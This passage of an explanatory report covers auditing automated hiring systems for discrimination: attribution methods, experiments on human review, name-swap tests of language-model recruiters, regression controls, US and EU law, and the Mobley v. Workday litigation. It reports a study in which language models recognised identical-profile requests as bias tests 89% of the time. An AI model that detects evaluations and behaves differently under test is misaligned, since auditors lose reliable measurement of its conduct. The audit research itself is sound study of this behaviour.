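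When explanation methods disagree about the deployed model, the auditor should first check that they explain the same output against the same reference cases. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense until someone states the assumptions behind each, and they offer a ten-item checklist for reporting them. If the conflict remains, the auditor can change the disputed input and rerun the model.

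### Scores and decisions

Applicants experience decisions, but attributions usually describe scores. Suppose the invented screen selects anyone who scores above zero, and consider P with two more applicants from group B, Q and R:

| Applicant | x1 | x2 | SHAP value of x2 | Score and decision | Score and decision if x2 were average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.06, select | 0.30, select |
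| Q | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.08 | −0.02, reject | 0.06, select |
| R | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.32 | −0.62, reject | −0.30, reject |

The postcode rating has its smallest attribution for Q, the only one of the three applicants whose decision it changed. An auditor who began with the largest attribution would start with R, who would have been rejected anyway. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports the same failure. In its tests of a hiring audit tool, the size of the attributions did not identify the decisions that had been changed. The tool instead separates suspected proxies from legitimate qualifications, alters the proxies and records whether the decision changes.

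The problem also affects comparisons between groups. The 0.35 gap is in average scores, not selection rates, and some of it may come from applicants far from the threshold. SHAP's fairness guide splits a gap in log-odds, so its charts do not show how many more women would get a loan. An auditor can examine selection rates more directly by giving SHAP a function that returns 1 for "select" and 0 for "reject". With the same background data for everyone, the attributions would then divide the 12-point gap in selection rates among the features. This takes longer to compute because the shortcut for linear models no longer applies.

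### Whether explanations help people spot unfair models

Companies often defend a classifier by saying that a person reviews its output alongside an explanation. Experiments provide little evidence that such review prevents discrimination.

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time. Participants saw ten borrowers at a time, with a model's prediction for each. The researchers had deliberately trained the model to be biased, so it predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. Some participants saw each borrower's gender. Others saw each borrower's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. About three-fifths of participants also saw a chart of how much each input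 had contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people recognise that the model was unfair when gender was on the chart, but not when university was. People who saw either chart approved fewer women than people who saw none. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the charts helped participants rationalise the model's predictions. The charts also made participants more accurate, but this is weak evidence for using them, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often than men.

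Halfway through, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. Without charts, this alone made no significant difference. Also telling people which universities were women's colleges made them more likely to call the model unfair but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. Among people who saw the university charts, disclosure improved awareness and decisions. An auditor who publishes a chart for the invented screen should therefore state beside it that x2 comes from the postcode and that group B's average is much lower.

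*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the model. Participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave the same recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes. LIME highlighted gendered words for one model and job-related words for the other.

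In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga reports that participants who saw gendered words highlighted were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the model than those who saw job-related words. Their overrides were no more accurate, but they reduced the gap in errors between men and women because participants moved more women into the "professor" category whether or not the model had been wrong about them. Highlighting job-related words widened the gap. The model's recommendations were equally biased in both conditions, so a reviewer reassured by job-related words would have been relying on something unrelated to the model's errors.

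*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the experiment, 48 non-experts decided parole cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's ethnic bias. Their decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the chart than when they decided alone. However, the improvement over recommendations without a chart was only marginal, and the researchers had balanced the recommendations in advance. The bias figures also came from a random number generator, so the chart could not have helped anyone identify a biased recommendation. It may simply have made people more careful.

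These participants were mostly paid crowdworkers, and a trained auditor with the full dataset should do better. But recruiters and caseworkers are not trained auditors either, so an audited organization that relies on human review should have to show from its own records that reviewers correct biased decisions.

### What explanations are good for

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, conclude from a survey of over 300 publications that explanations calculated after training cannot certify a model as fair. Whether a person's group changes how a model reaches its decision is a causal question, and observed data cannot answer it without causal assumptions. A model's owner can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless. Both points count against clearing a classifier because its explanation chart looks clean, but they are much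 weaker objections to starting an investigation because a chart looks suspicious.

Explanations have a good record of exposing faults that accuracy figures don't show. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of posts it had not seen. LIME showed that one prediction relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test posts came from the same collection, so relying on this accidental pattern raised the model's measured accuracy. A hiring screen could similarly learn to give higher scores to applications in a file format that one recruitment agency's candidates happen to use.

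Attributions can also reveal biases that cancel out. In one simulation in SHAP's guide, missing records of women's defaults made women look safer, while under-reported job histories made them look riskier. The overall gap between women and men disappeared, but splitting it by input showed both effects.

This use of explanations is older than SHAP. Datta, Sen and Zick developed a family of measures called Quantitative Input Influence, both for reports that accompany individual decisions and for testing systems. In an audit, such measures are most useful for producing a short list of inputs to test.

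For the invented screen, the list starts with the postcode rating. The auditor can ask the vendor how it calculates the rating, then check whether the rating predicts job performance among people with the same skills-test result. The auditor can also set x2 to zero for all 2,500 applicants, run the screen again and count the decisions that change. The gap in average scores would fall from 0.35 to 0.15, but the auditor would need the new decisions to count how many people in group B had been rejected because of their postcode.

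## Testing whether a protected trait changes the decision

Setting the postcode rating to zero and rerunning the screen tests the effect of one input. Race and sex are often not inputs, so an auditor has to test their effect by changing something that signals them. In a counterfactual query, the auditor usually submits the same application under two names that signal different races or sexes and checks whether the decision changes.

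### From job adverts to software

This design comes from the audit studies described earlier (labour economists call them correspondence studies), in which researchers send employers fictitious CVs under different names. In the best-known example, from 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago. CVs with White names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer.

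A human recruiter would notice the same résumé arriving twice under different names, so studies of recruiters have to vary the résumés and compare average results. An auditor testing software can submit the same résumé under both names and compare the two decisions directly.

A name can suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race and gender, so auditors should use many names for each group. They should also check that the system infers the intended race and gender from the names, because otherwise a finding of no effect could simply mean that it didn't. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, asked each language model to state the race and gender of the invented applicants. In most cases, the model's answers matched the intended group over 90% of the time.

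Some systems give different answers to the same input. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) measures this with a "null counterfactual", which means scoring the unchanged CVs several times and using the variation in scores as a baseline for the effect of changing the name.

### Counting the decisions that change

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 résumés to an invented résumé screener, each under a group A name and a group B name:

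| | Selected under group B name | Rejected under group B name |
|---|---|---|
| **Selected under group A name** | 470 | 30 |
| **Rejected under group A name** | 10 | 490 |

The 960 résumés with the same decision under both names tell the auditor nothing about which name does better. McNemar's test uses only the other 40. If neither group's names had an advantage, each of those 40 would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The auditor would expect about 20 in each direction, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼) = 3.16. The observed 30 is 10 above that, so z = 10 ÷ 3.16 = 3.16. McNemar's statistic is the square of z, which simplifies to

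(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 10)² ÷ (30 + 10) = 10,

where b and c are the counts in the two directions. The p-value is about 0.002. Some auditors, including Gao and colleagues, subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 9.0 here and a p-value of about 0.003.

The net effect is (30 − 10) ÷ 1,000, or 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.2. Pairing makes such a small effect detectable. If the auditor had sent 1,000 résumés under group A names and a different 1,000 under group B names, selection rates of 50% and 48% would give a z-score of only 0.9.

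The net effect also understates how many decisions changed. The two versions got different decisions for 40 résumés, or 4%, and an auditor should report the number of changes in each direction. If the screener has a random element, the auditor can rerun unchanged résumés to see how many of those 40 decisions would have changed anyway. Random changes should fall about equally in both directions, so they do not bias the net effect.

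### Why the gap in outcomes can be much larger

Suppose the screener selected 50% of real applicants in group A and 38% in group B, as in the invented hiring screen. The names would account for about 2 points of that 12-point gap. The rest would come from other résumé content that differs between the groups, such as qualifications, employment gaps, schools and addresses. Some of that content may be relevant to the job, and some may be a proxy for the protected trait. A name swap cannot distinguish the two because it leaves all of that content unchanged.

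Gaebler and colleagues found this pattern in real applications. They asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to rate 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. Removing names, pronouns and other obvious clues hardly changed the impact ratios, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and gender quite accurately from what remained. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports something similar for 620 invented résumés, where language models recovered applicants' background from the prose at a rate of 0.757.

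Changing the name on an application can affect ratings in the opposite direction to the gap in outcomes between groups. When Gaebler and colleagues changed the names, pronouns and titles in these applications, language models generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than white ones. Yet among the real applicants, GPT-3.5 was more likely to give white people at least a 4, although that estimate was imprecise.

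A paired test isolates the effect of a name only if the two versions are otherwise identical. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five language models to estimate a salary for each. Estimates for the male versions were 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, but the versions also differed in wording, with adjectives such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers therefore gave both versions of 300 résumés the same wording and tested four of the models in two recruiter roles. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only four of the eight combinations of model and role, where they explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

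### An audit of fourteen language models

Gao and colleagues applied the correspondence design to language models acting as recruiters. They took about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of fictitious candidates for each. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should advance to a phone screen. This produced 24,024 pairs per model. These are four of the 14 results:

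| Model | Only the white name advanced | Only the Black name advanced | Gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 points |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 points |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, though two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests. The other four showed no significant gap. On gender, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women.

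Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but their older generation consists of a single model. They acknowledge that the results depend on the model, its training date and the prompt. The test used only one prompt and did not include any employer's actual system, so it cannot show whether a commercial screening product built on one of these models is biased.

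GPT-oss-120b gave the two candidates different answers in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12%, although the net gap was close to zero. Without repeat runs, it is unclear how many of these differences came from the names. Gao and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely answer, which they treat as removing randomness, but a model with this setting can still answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next.

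A model may also favour different groups in different tasks. In this audit, GPT-4o-mini advanced women more often than men, by 1.85 points. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the same model, acting as an ordinary recruiter, estimated salaries $899 higher for the male versions, which also had male-coded wording. An auditor should therefore ask the model for the same output the employer uses.

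### Auditing one decision at a time

A name swap measures an average effect across a set of résumés, but an applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs to know about that particular decision. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, published in August 2026, addresses this with the tool mentioned earlier. The tool gives every applicant the advantaged group's values for protected traits and their proxies, while leaving merit features such as education unchanged. It then checks whether the decision changes and records how far the score moves.

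The main test used Adult, a US census dataset, and treated an income above $50,000 as "advance to the next stage". The audited model was a logistic regression that used sex, race and an age marker. Changing these protected inputs altered 8.0% of decisions. In 0.90% of all cases, the model rejected an applicant who would have advanced with the inputs changed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would find 55% of these harmed applicants, compared with 6% if reviewers chose cases by group membership.

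The remaining 7.1% of decisions changed from "advance" to "reject", which is surprising because the test gives everyone the advantaged group's values. One possible reason is that the age marker counts being 40 or over as a disadvantage, even though older people often earn more. An employer who read the 8.0% as the share of people harmed would overstate the harm almost ninefold.

The paper lists several limits. The audited models were built for the study rather than supplied by a vendor. The tool also misses any proxy that isn't listed. Reversing every flagged decision raised women's impact ratio from 0.078 to 0.449, still well below 0.8, because education and working hours are correlated with sex.

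### Regression when the auditor has only records

An auditor who cannot query the system can compare similar people in its records. A regression with controls estimates the gap between groups among people who share other recorded features:

selected = a + b × (1 if in group B) + c × (control).

Here "selected" is 1 or 0, and b is the gap between the groups at the same value of the control. Suppose the invented hiring screen's log marks some applicants as "strong":

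| | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Not strong | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 70 of 350 (20%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 190 of 500 (38%) |

Without the control, b is −0.12. With it, b is exactly 0. Which result the auditor should believe depends on what "strong" means.

If "strong" records a forklift licence that the job requires, the control belongs in the regression. Leaving it out would make the screen appear to penalise group B when it only checks for licences. But if "strong" is a rating from managers who marked down equally good people in group B, the screen passes on the managers' bias, and controlling for the rating hides it. The logged data are identical in both cases, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the two.

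Adding more controls does not automatically make a test safer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, discuss a study of prosecutors that found similar charging rates for Black and white people whose files matched on charges, prior arrests and other features. They argue that choosing which features must match is a moral judgement about who deserves equal treatment, and that researchers should state and defend that judgement.

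Even with a better statistical method, someone still has to choose which features to control for. Ferrara describes a test for rankings whose formula is hidden. It removes whatever the chosen features explain from both the ranking and the protected trait, then measures any association that remains. This can catch patterns that a simple regression would miss. A sensible report would give the gap with and without each disputed control and explain what the control measures.

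### Whether race or sex can change while all else stays fixed

Some scholars object to the basic idea behind these tests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that nobody can change a person's race while holding everything else constant. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan without identification.

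The argument starts from the view that race is a social category, created by practices such as slavery and segregation, with no biological basis. If so, race affects what other facts about a person mean. A researcher might give a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma, but segregation left many Black neighbourhoods with worse schools, so an employer may value the two diplomas differently. Naming the same mostly white school on both résumés does not make them equivalent, because employers may make new assumptions about the Black applicant who went there. Similarly, a man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts differ in more than sex, because wearing a skirt is unconventional for a man.

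*What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), which Kohler-Hausmann wrote with the philosopher Lily Hu, makes a related criticism of causal diagrams. Such a diagram might show sex as a separate point with an arrow to choice of university department, which implies that sex would be the same thing without the arrow. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think patterns like men and women choosing different departments are part of what sex is as a social category.

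Kohler-Hausmann still considers audit studies valuable. In her view, a gap in callbacks is evidence of discrimination because most people already believe that applicants with those credentials deserve the same response, which the experiment alone does not establish.

One reply is that audits change the employer's perception of race, which is easier to manipulate than race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that this perception includes beliefs about other things, such as income and criminal records, so it cannot be isolated either. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, objects instead that a callback study can detect discrimination without anyone knowing who on the hiring committee perceived the applicant's race, or when.

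Weinberger proposes that audits manipulate a signal of race without changing anyone's race. A name, for example, normally carries information about a person's race. The researcher assigns names at random and observes how the employer responds. Weinberger accepts that social facts and moral judgements help determine what counts as such a signal.

In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) think this reply concedes too much and argue that race itself can be a cause. They compare race to the colour red, which covers crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, changing a crimson object to blue changes both its exact shade and whether it is red. Similarly, a change in race consists of changes in the more specific features that make it up. Researchers have to state which features those are, and others can then dispute the list.

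For a software audit, Weinberger's account seems sufficient. If swapping names reliably changes a screener's decisions, the screener is responding to names, whichever theory of race is correct. Kohler-Hausmann's objection matters more when the auditor decides what else should match between the two résumés. If a résumé lists membership of a society for Black engineers, the auditor could keep it in the version with a white-sounding name, delete it or replace it with a general engineering society, and each choice would test something different. Publishing the full text of both versions would let readers see what the auditor changed.

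### What a null result leaves open

As with selection rates, a null result may only mean that the test was too small. If 22 résumés had been selected only under the group A name and 18 only under the group B name, the net effect would be 0.4 points, which is far from significant, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 1.6 points. An effect at the upper end would mean about 1,600 fewer selections for group B in every 100,000 applications.

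Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how much work it takes to make a null result informative. They sent five language models 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, varying the names to signal different races and genders. The models rated people one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people together. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

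Vohra and Ravikiran then worked out which effects they could have missed. An earlier study of charitable aid had found a ranking penalty of 0.067 positions. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty that large in hiring, but not in lending or emergency care. They also planted artificial disparities in the emergency rankings. Their method reliably recovered large ones, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

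The format of the test can also produce a null result. The models ranked the four people equal every time when their profiles were identical apart from their names, and also when the profiles differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked afterwards what the identical-profile requests were for, the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. That fell to 2% when profiles of different quality disguised the comparison, so Vohra and Ravikiran used the disguised version for their ranking results. Even in that version, being listed first helped a candidate by 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. An auditor who always listed group A first could mistake this order effect for bias in favour of group A.

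Even if changing the name does not affect a decision, other signals of a protected trait still might. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Some systems, such as the pymetrics models, never receive a name, so swapping names cannot test them.

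## From a measured disparity to a finding of discrimination

An auditor who has measured a gap and traced it to an input still cannot say whether the employer broke the law. That depends partly on questions outside the data, such as whether the employer needs the input and whether an alternative would have worked equally well. To see how a US court would approach these questions, suppose that A and B are racial groups and that rejected applicants from group B sue the employer over the invented hiring screen.

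### Four stages of a disparate-impact case

Congress added disparate impact to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991, 20 years after the Duke Power case, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. A Title VII case about the screen would go through four stages:

| Stage | Who has to prove it | What an audit can supply | What the audit leaves open |
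|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the practice | Applicants | A list of the steps, inputs, versions and thresholds | Whether the court will treat one input as a separate practice |
| Show that it caused a disparity | Applicants | Selection rates, significance tests and a rerun without the practice | Whether the gap is large enough |
| Justify the practice | Employer | Evidence on whether the score predicts job performance | Whether the employer needs that prediction |
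| Offer a less discriminatory alternative | Applicants | Results for other versions of the screen | Whether the employer refused to adopt one |

The applicants could challenge the whole screen or only the postcode rating, which accounts for 0.20 of the 0.35 gap in average scores. Title VII lets them treat a process as a single practice only if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The parts of this screen are easy to separate because it adds up two inputs, but the parts of a large neural network may be hard to separate. The employer would rather defend the whole screen, since it includes a skills test.

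To show a disparity, the applicants would point to the impact ratio of 0.76 and the z of 4.8. No single cut-off binds the courts, but a gap of that size would probably be enough. The employer's best reply is that among qualified applicants the screen selected 75% of group B and 80% of group A. That ratio is 0.94, and chance could explain the difference. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) in *Mobley v. Workday*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that applicants need not show they were qualified to make a basic disparate-impact claim. It also accepted that mixing qualified and unqualified people might make the disparity harder to prove later. The auditor should therefore report both ratios and explain how the employer decided who was qualified.

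The applicants also have to connect the gap to the practice, and rerunning the screen without the postcode rating gives much better evidence of that connection than a SHAP chart. The employer cannot defend the screen by showing that its overall hiring was balanced, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a fair final result does not excuse a test that unfairly removes people along the way.

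The employer then has to show that the practice is "job related" and consistent with business necessity. This requires evidence that the postcode rating predicts job performance over and above the skills test, which equal precision across groups does not provide. Suppose the employer looks at past employees with similar test results. Of 200 with a high rating, 156 (78%) performed well, and of 200 with a low rating, 154 (77%) did. The one-point difference gives little support for using the rating, although the margin of error is about eight points either way. If managers judged who "performed well", the auditor would have to check those judgments too.

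If the employer justifies the rating, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less effect on group B. Age cases are easier for employers because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA) lets them rely on any reasonable factor other than age, even one that is not a business necessity.

An impact ratio published under New York City's Local Law 144 is relevant mainly to the disparity stage, so an employer that has only that number has not prepared for most of the case.

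### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

A search for a version of the screen that does the job as well with a smaller disparity might go like this:

1. Decide what the screen is for and measure how well the current version does it.
2. Build other versions by dropping or reweighting inputs, changing the label, or adding a penalty for group gaps during training.
3. Run every version on the same past applicants.
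4. Keep the versions that do the job about as well and have a smaller disparity.
5. Retest the best of them on applicants whose records played no part in the search.

Suppose the auditor of the hiring screen tries three alternatives, each set to select 1,190 people as the current screen does:

| Version | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio | Qualified people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
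| Current screen | 1,000 | 190 | 0.76 | 950 |
| Half the weight on the postcode rating | 985 | 205 | 0.83 | 952 |
| No postcode rating | 970 | 220 | 0.91 | 945 |
| Retrained with a penalty for group gaps | 952 | 238 | 1.00 | 915 |

Halving the weight improves both results, so the employer would struggle to explain refusing to do it. Dropping the rating loses five qualified people out of 950. If this version replaced 100 of the people selected with 100 others, chance could easily change the number of qualified people by seven, so the loss of five may be due to chance. The retrained version loses 35, which is harder to dismiss. Courts have no agreed way to weigh qualified hires against a narrower gap, so the auditor should publish the whole table and leave that judgement to them.

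A real example of such an alternative is the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues retrained to predict illness instead of cost. Whether it works as well as the original depends on whether the hospital wants to find sick patients or expensive ones.

Critics have good reasons to distrust a search when the auditor reports only the best version. If an auditor tried 200 versions that were no better than the current one, and their results were independent, the best would appear to find about 19 additional qualified people by chance. Retesting on new applicants shows that most of this apparent gain is luck. A version can also look better on one metric and worse on another, as happened when Pitsiorlas and colleagues equalised selection rates.

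Another complaint is that the search for alternatives never ends, because a developer could always try one more model. This counts against a legal duty to find the best possible version, but it has less force in a lawsuit, where the applicants have to propose a particular alternative. To find one, they need the employer's model and data, which are hard for them to get.

The strongest legal objection is that choosing a model for its racial results is itself racial discrimination. Without the postcode rating, the screen selects 30 fewer people from group A. Title VII forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs by race, so the auditor cannot offer a lower threshold for group B as an alternative. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a firefighters' promotion test because of its racial results. But the Court also said that,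 before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Changing the postcode weight before the next round of hiring looks much more like designing a test than discarding one. The legality of training with a penalty that uses race is less certain, even if the finished model never receives race as an input.

### Disparate treatment and indirect discrimination

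If the employer had chosen the postcode rating to keep group B out, that would be disparate treatment, to which business necessity is no defence. The applicants would need evidence of the reason for the choice, such as an email, a design document or a vendor's warning that the employer ignored. Unequal selection rates could support that evidence but would rarely be enough on their own.

A counterfactual query gives stronger evidence of disparate treatment than a difference in rates does. In the invented example, changing the names changed some of the résumé screener's decisions, but it is less clear whether anyone intended this. A lawyer would want to know when the employer learned of the result and whether it kept using the screener.

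European law instead distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait, whatever the motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. An applicant first presents facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer then has to disprove it. Those facts can be statistics, such as the confusion matrices that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used against the Dutch tax office.

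The table of alternatives matters more in the EU than in the US, because the EU's necessity test requires the employer to explain why it needs the current screen, whereas US applicants have to produce a better version themselves. That explanation becomes very difficult if an auditor shows that the screen works slightly better with half the weight on postcode.

### Separating harm from illegality

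None of these tests measures what people lost. To measure that, the auditor has to establish that someone used the classifier's output and that it changed outcomes, and then determine how those changes affected people.

Suppose the employer's records show that recruiters opened only the applications the screen had selected, which establishes that the employer used its results. The auditor reruns the screen without the postcode rating. It now selects 36 of the 310 people in group B it had rejected, and rejects six of the 190 it had selected. The net increase is 30, as in the table above, but removing the rating changed the result for 42 people in the group. If the employer eventually hires one in ten of the people it selects, about four of the 36 would have been hired. All 36 lost an interview, and nobody can say which of them would have got a job.

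If the postcode rating had strongly predicted performance and no alternative had predicted it nearly as well, using it could have been lawful, even though the same 36 people would still have missed the same interviews. Applicants can also challenge a practice before anyone proves a loss. The Northern District of California explained in its 2025 order that applicants who want a court to change a practice need only show that it denied them an equal footing and that they intend to apply again. Those who want damages may have to show that they were in a position to get the job.

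### Mobley v. Workday

This difference matters in the best-known US case about AI hiring. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued it in February 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through companies using its tools and been rejected every time. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from the radio station BIN 1230, draws on Reuters' coverage and reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours and that Mobley's CV named Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signalled race.

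Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate-impact claims proceed, which originally covered race, age and disability. Mobley and three other plaintiffs later added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris describe in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. In June 2026, Lin allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools could use medical leave as a proxy for disability.

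Workday's main defence is that its customers make the decisions and, as it told HR Dive, "maintain full control". Lin's answer so far depends on what the software does. If it only applied criteria that the employer had chosen, Workday would be like the maker of a spreadsheet and would not be liable as the employer's agent. The plaintiffs allege that the software also recommends some candidates over others. An auditor can provide evidence on this point by recording which settings came from the vendor and which from the customer. That record also helps in interpreting a rejection within hours, which could come from an AI score or from an employer's own rule that applicants must hold a licence.

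On 16 May 2025, Lin granted preliminary certification of a collective action on age. This let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged 40 and over, who could then choose to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard a "low bar", and Lin made no finding that the tools discriminate. To belong to the collective, a person must have applied since 24 September 2020 and meet three conditions:

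- Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
- The employer received that result, or Workday rejected the application automatically.

One feature, Candidate Skills Match, rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job, with results such as "strong", "good", "fair" and "low". Lin said that a "low" rating could count as a denied recommendation, but left the parties to work out whether "good" or "fair" would. An auditor must similarly decide which results count as "selected".

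More than 15,000 people joined the collective. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to decertify it, which would leave its members to sue individually, and to refuse the plaintiffs' separate request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of members, "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it.

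These gaps are serious because they concern use, disparity and cause. But they don't show that the AI did not score people. In 2025 Workday confirmed that, with a customer's consent, it could identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match rating. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its customers' applicant data, finding that it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some of the customers the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday instead, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

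The missing ages are easier to work around. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy. This would misclassify people who graduated late, and applicants who fear age discrimination may leave the year out.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and the nearly 500 that had not. As described, this comparison shows very little because it doesn't use selection rates. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. At that rate, most applicants would report rejection or silence from either kind of employer, even if the AI features were heavily biased. Comparing selection rates for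 older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on would be more informative.

Workday has results that might help answer the question, but the plaintiffs cannot see them. In the same May ruling, the magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, because its lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive that protection by stating in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. A company can therefore publicize its testing while keeping the results out of a lawsuit. Such a statement deserves little weight unless the company also releases the results.

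Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027. Decertification would end the joint age case without a ruling on whether the tools are biased.

### The dispute over disparate impact

Mobley's case depends on disparate impact, a theory that the US government now wants to eliminate. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order argues that the law should treat people as individuals, and that disparate impact in certain circumstances creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. It says that employers avoid useful tests or balance their results by race to escape lawsuits, and it concludes that the theory violates the Constitution.

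The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, argues that the order rests on a misunderstanding of the law. The order's description of the presumption looks exaggerated. The group B applicants would have to prove that the screen caused the gap, and they would lose if the employer justified the screen and they could offer no alternative.

The worry about racial balancing is more serious, because a company that fears a lawsuit may tune its model only until the impact ratio passes 0.8, whether or not that makes it a better screen. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that courts must require proof of causation so that defendants do not resort to quotas.

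Cases like the postcode rating are the best argument for the theory. The rating can exclude people from group B even if nobody thought about race, so there may be no motive to find. If the law covered only disparate treatment, the employer could keep the rating even if it predicted nothing. The order's appeal to merit is also weak against the version with half the postcode weight, which selects a slightly larger number of qualified people. It is stronger against the retrained version, which gives up 35 qualified people to equalize selection rates.

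### The law as of December 2026

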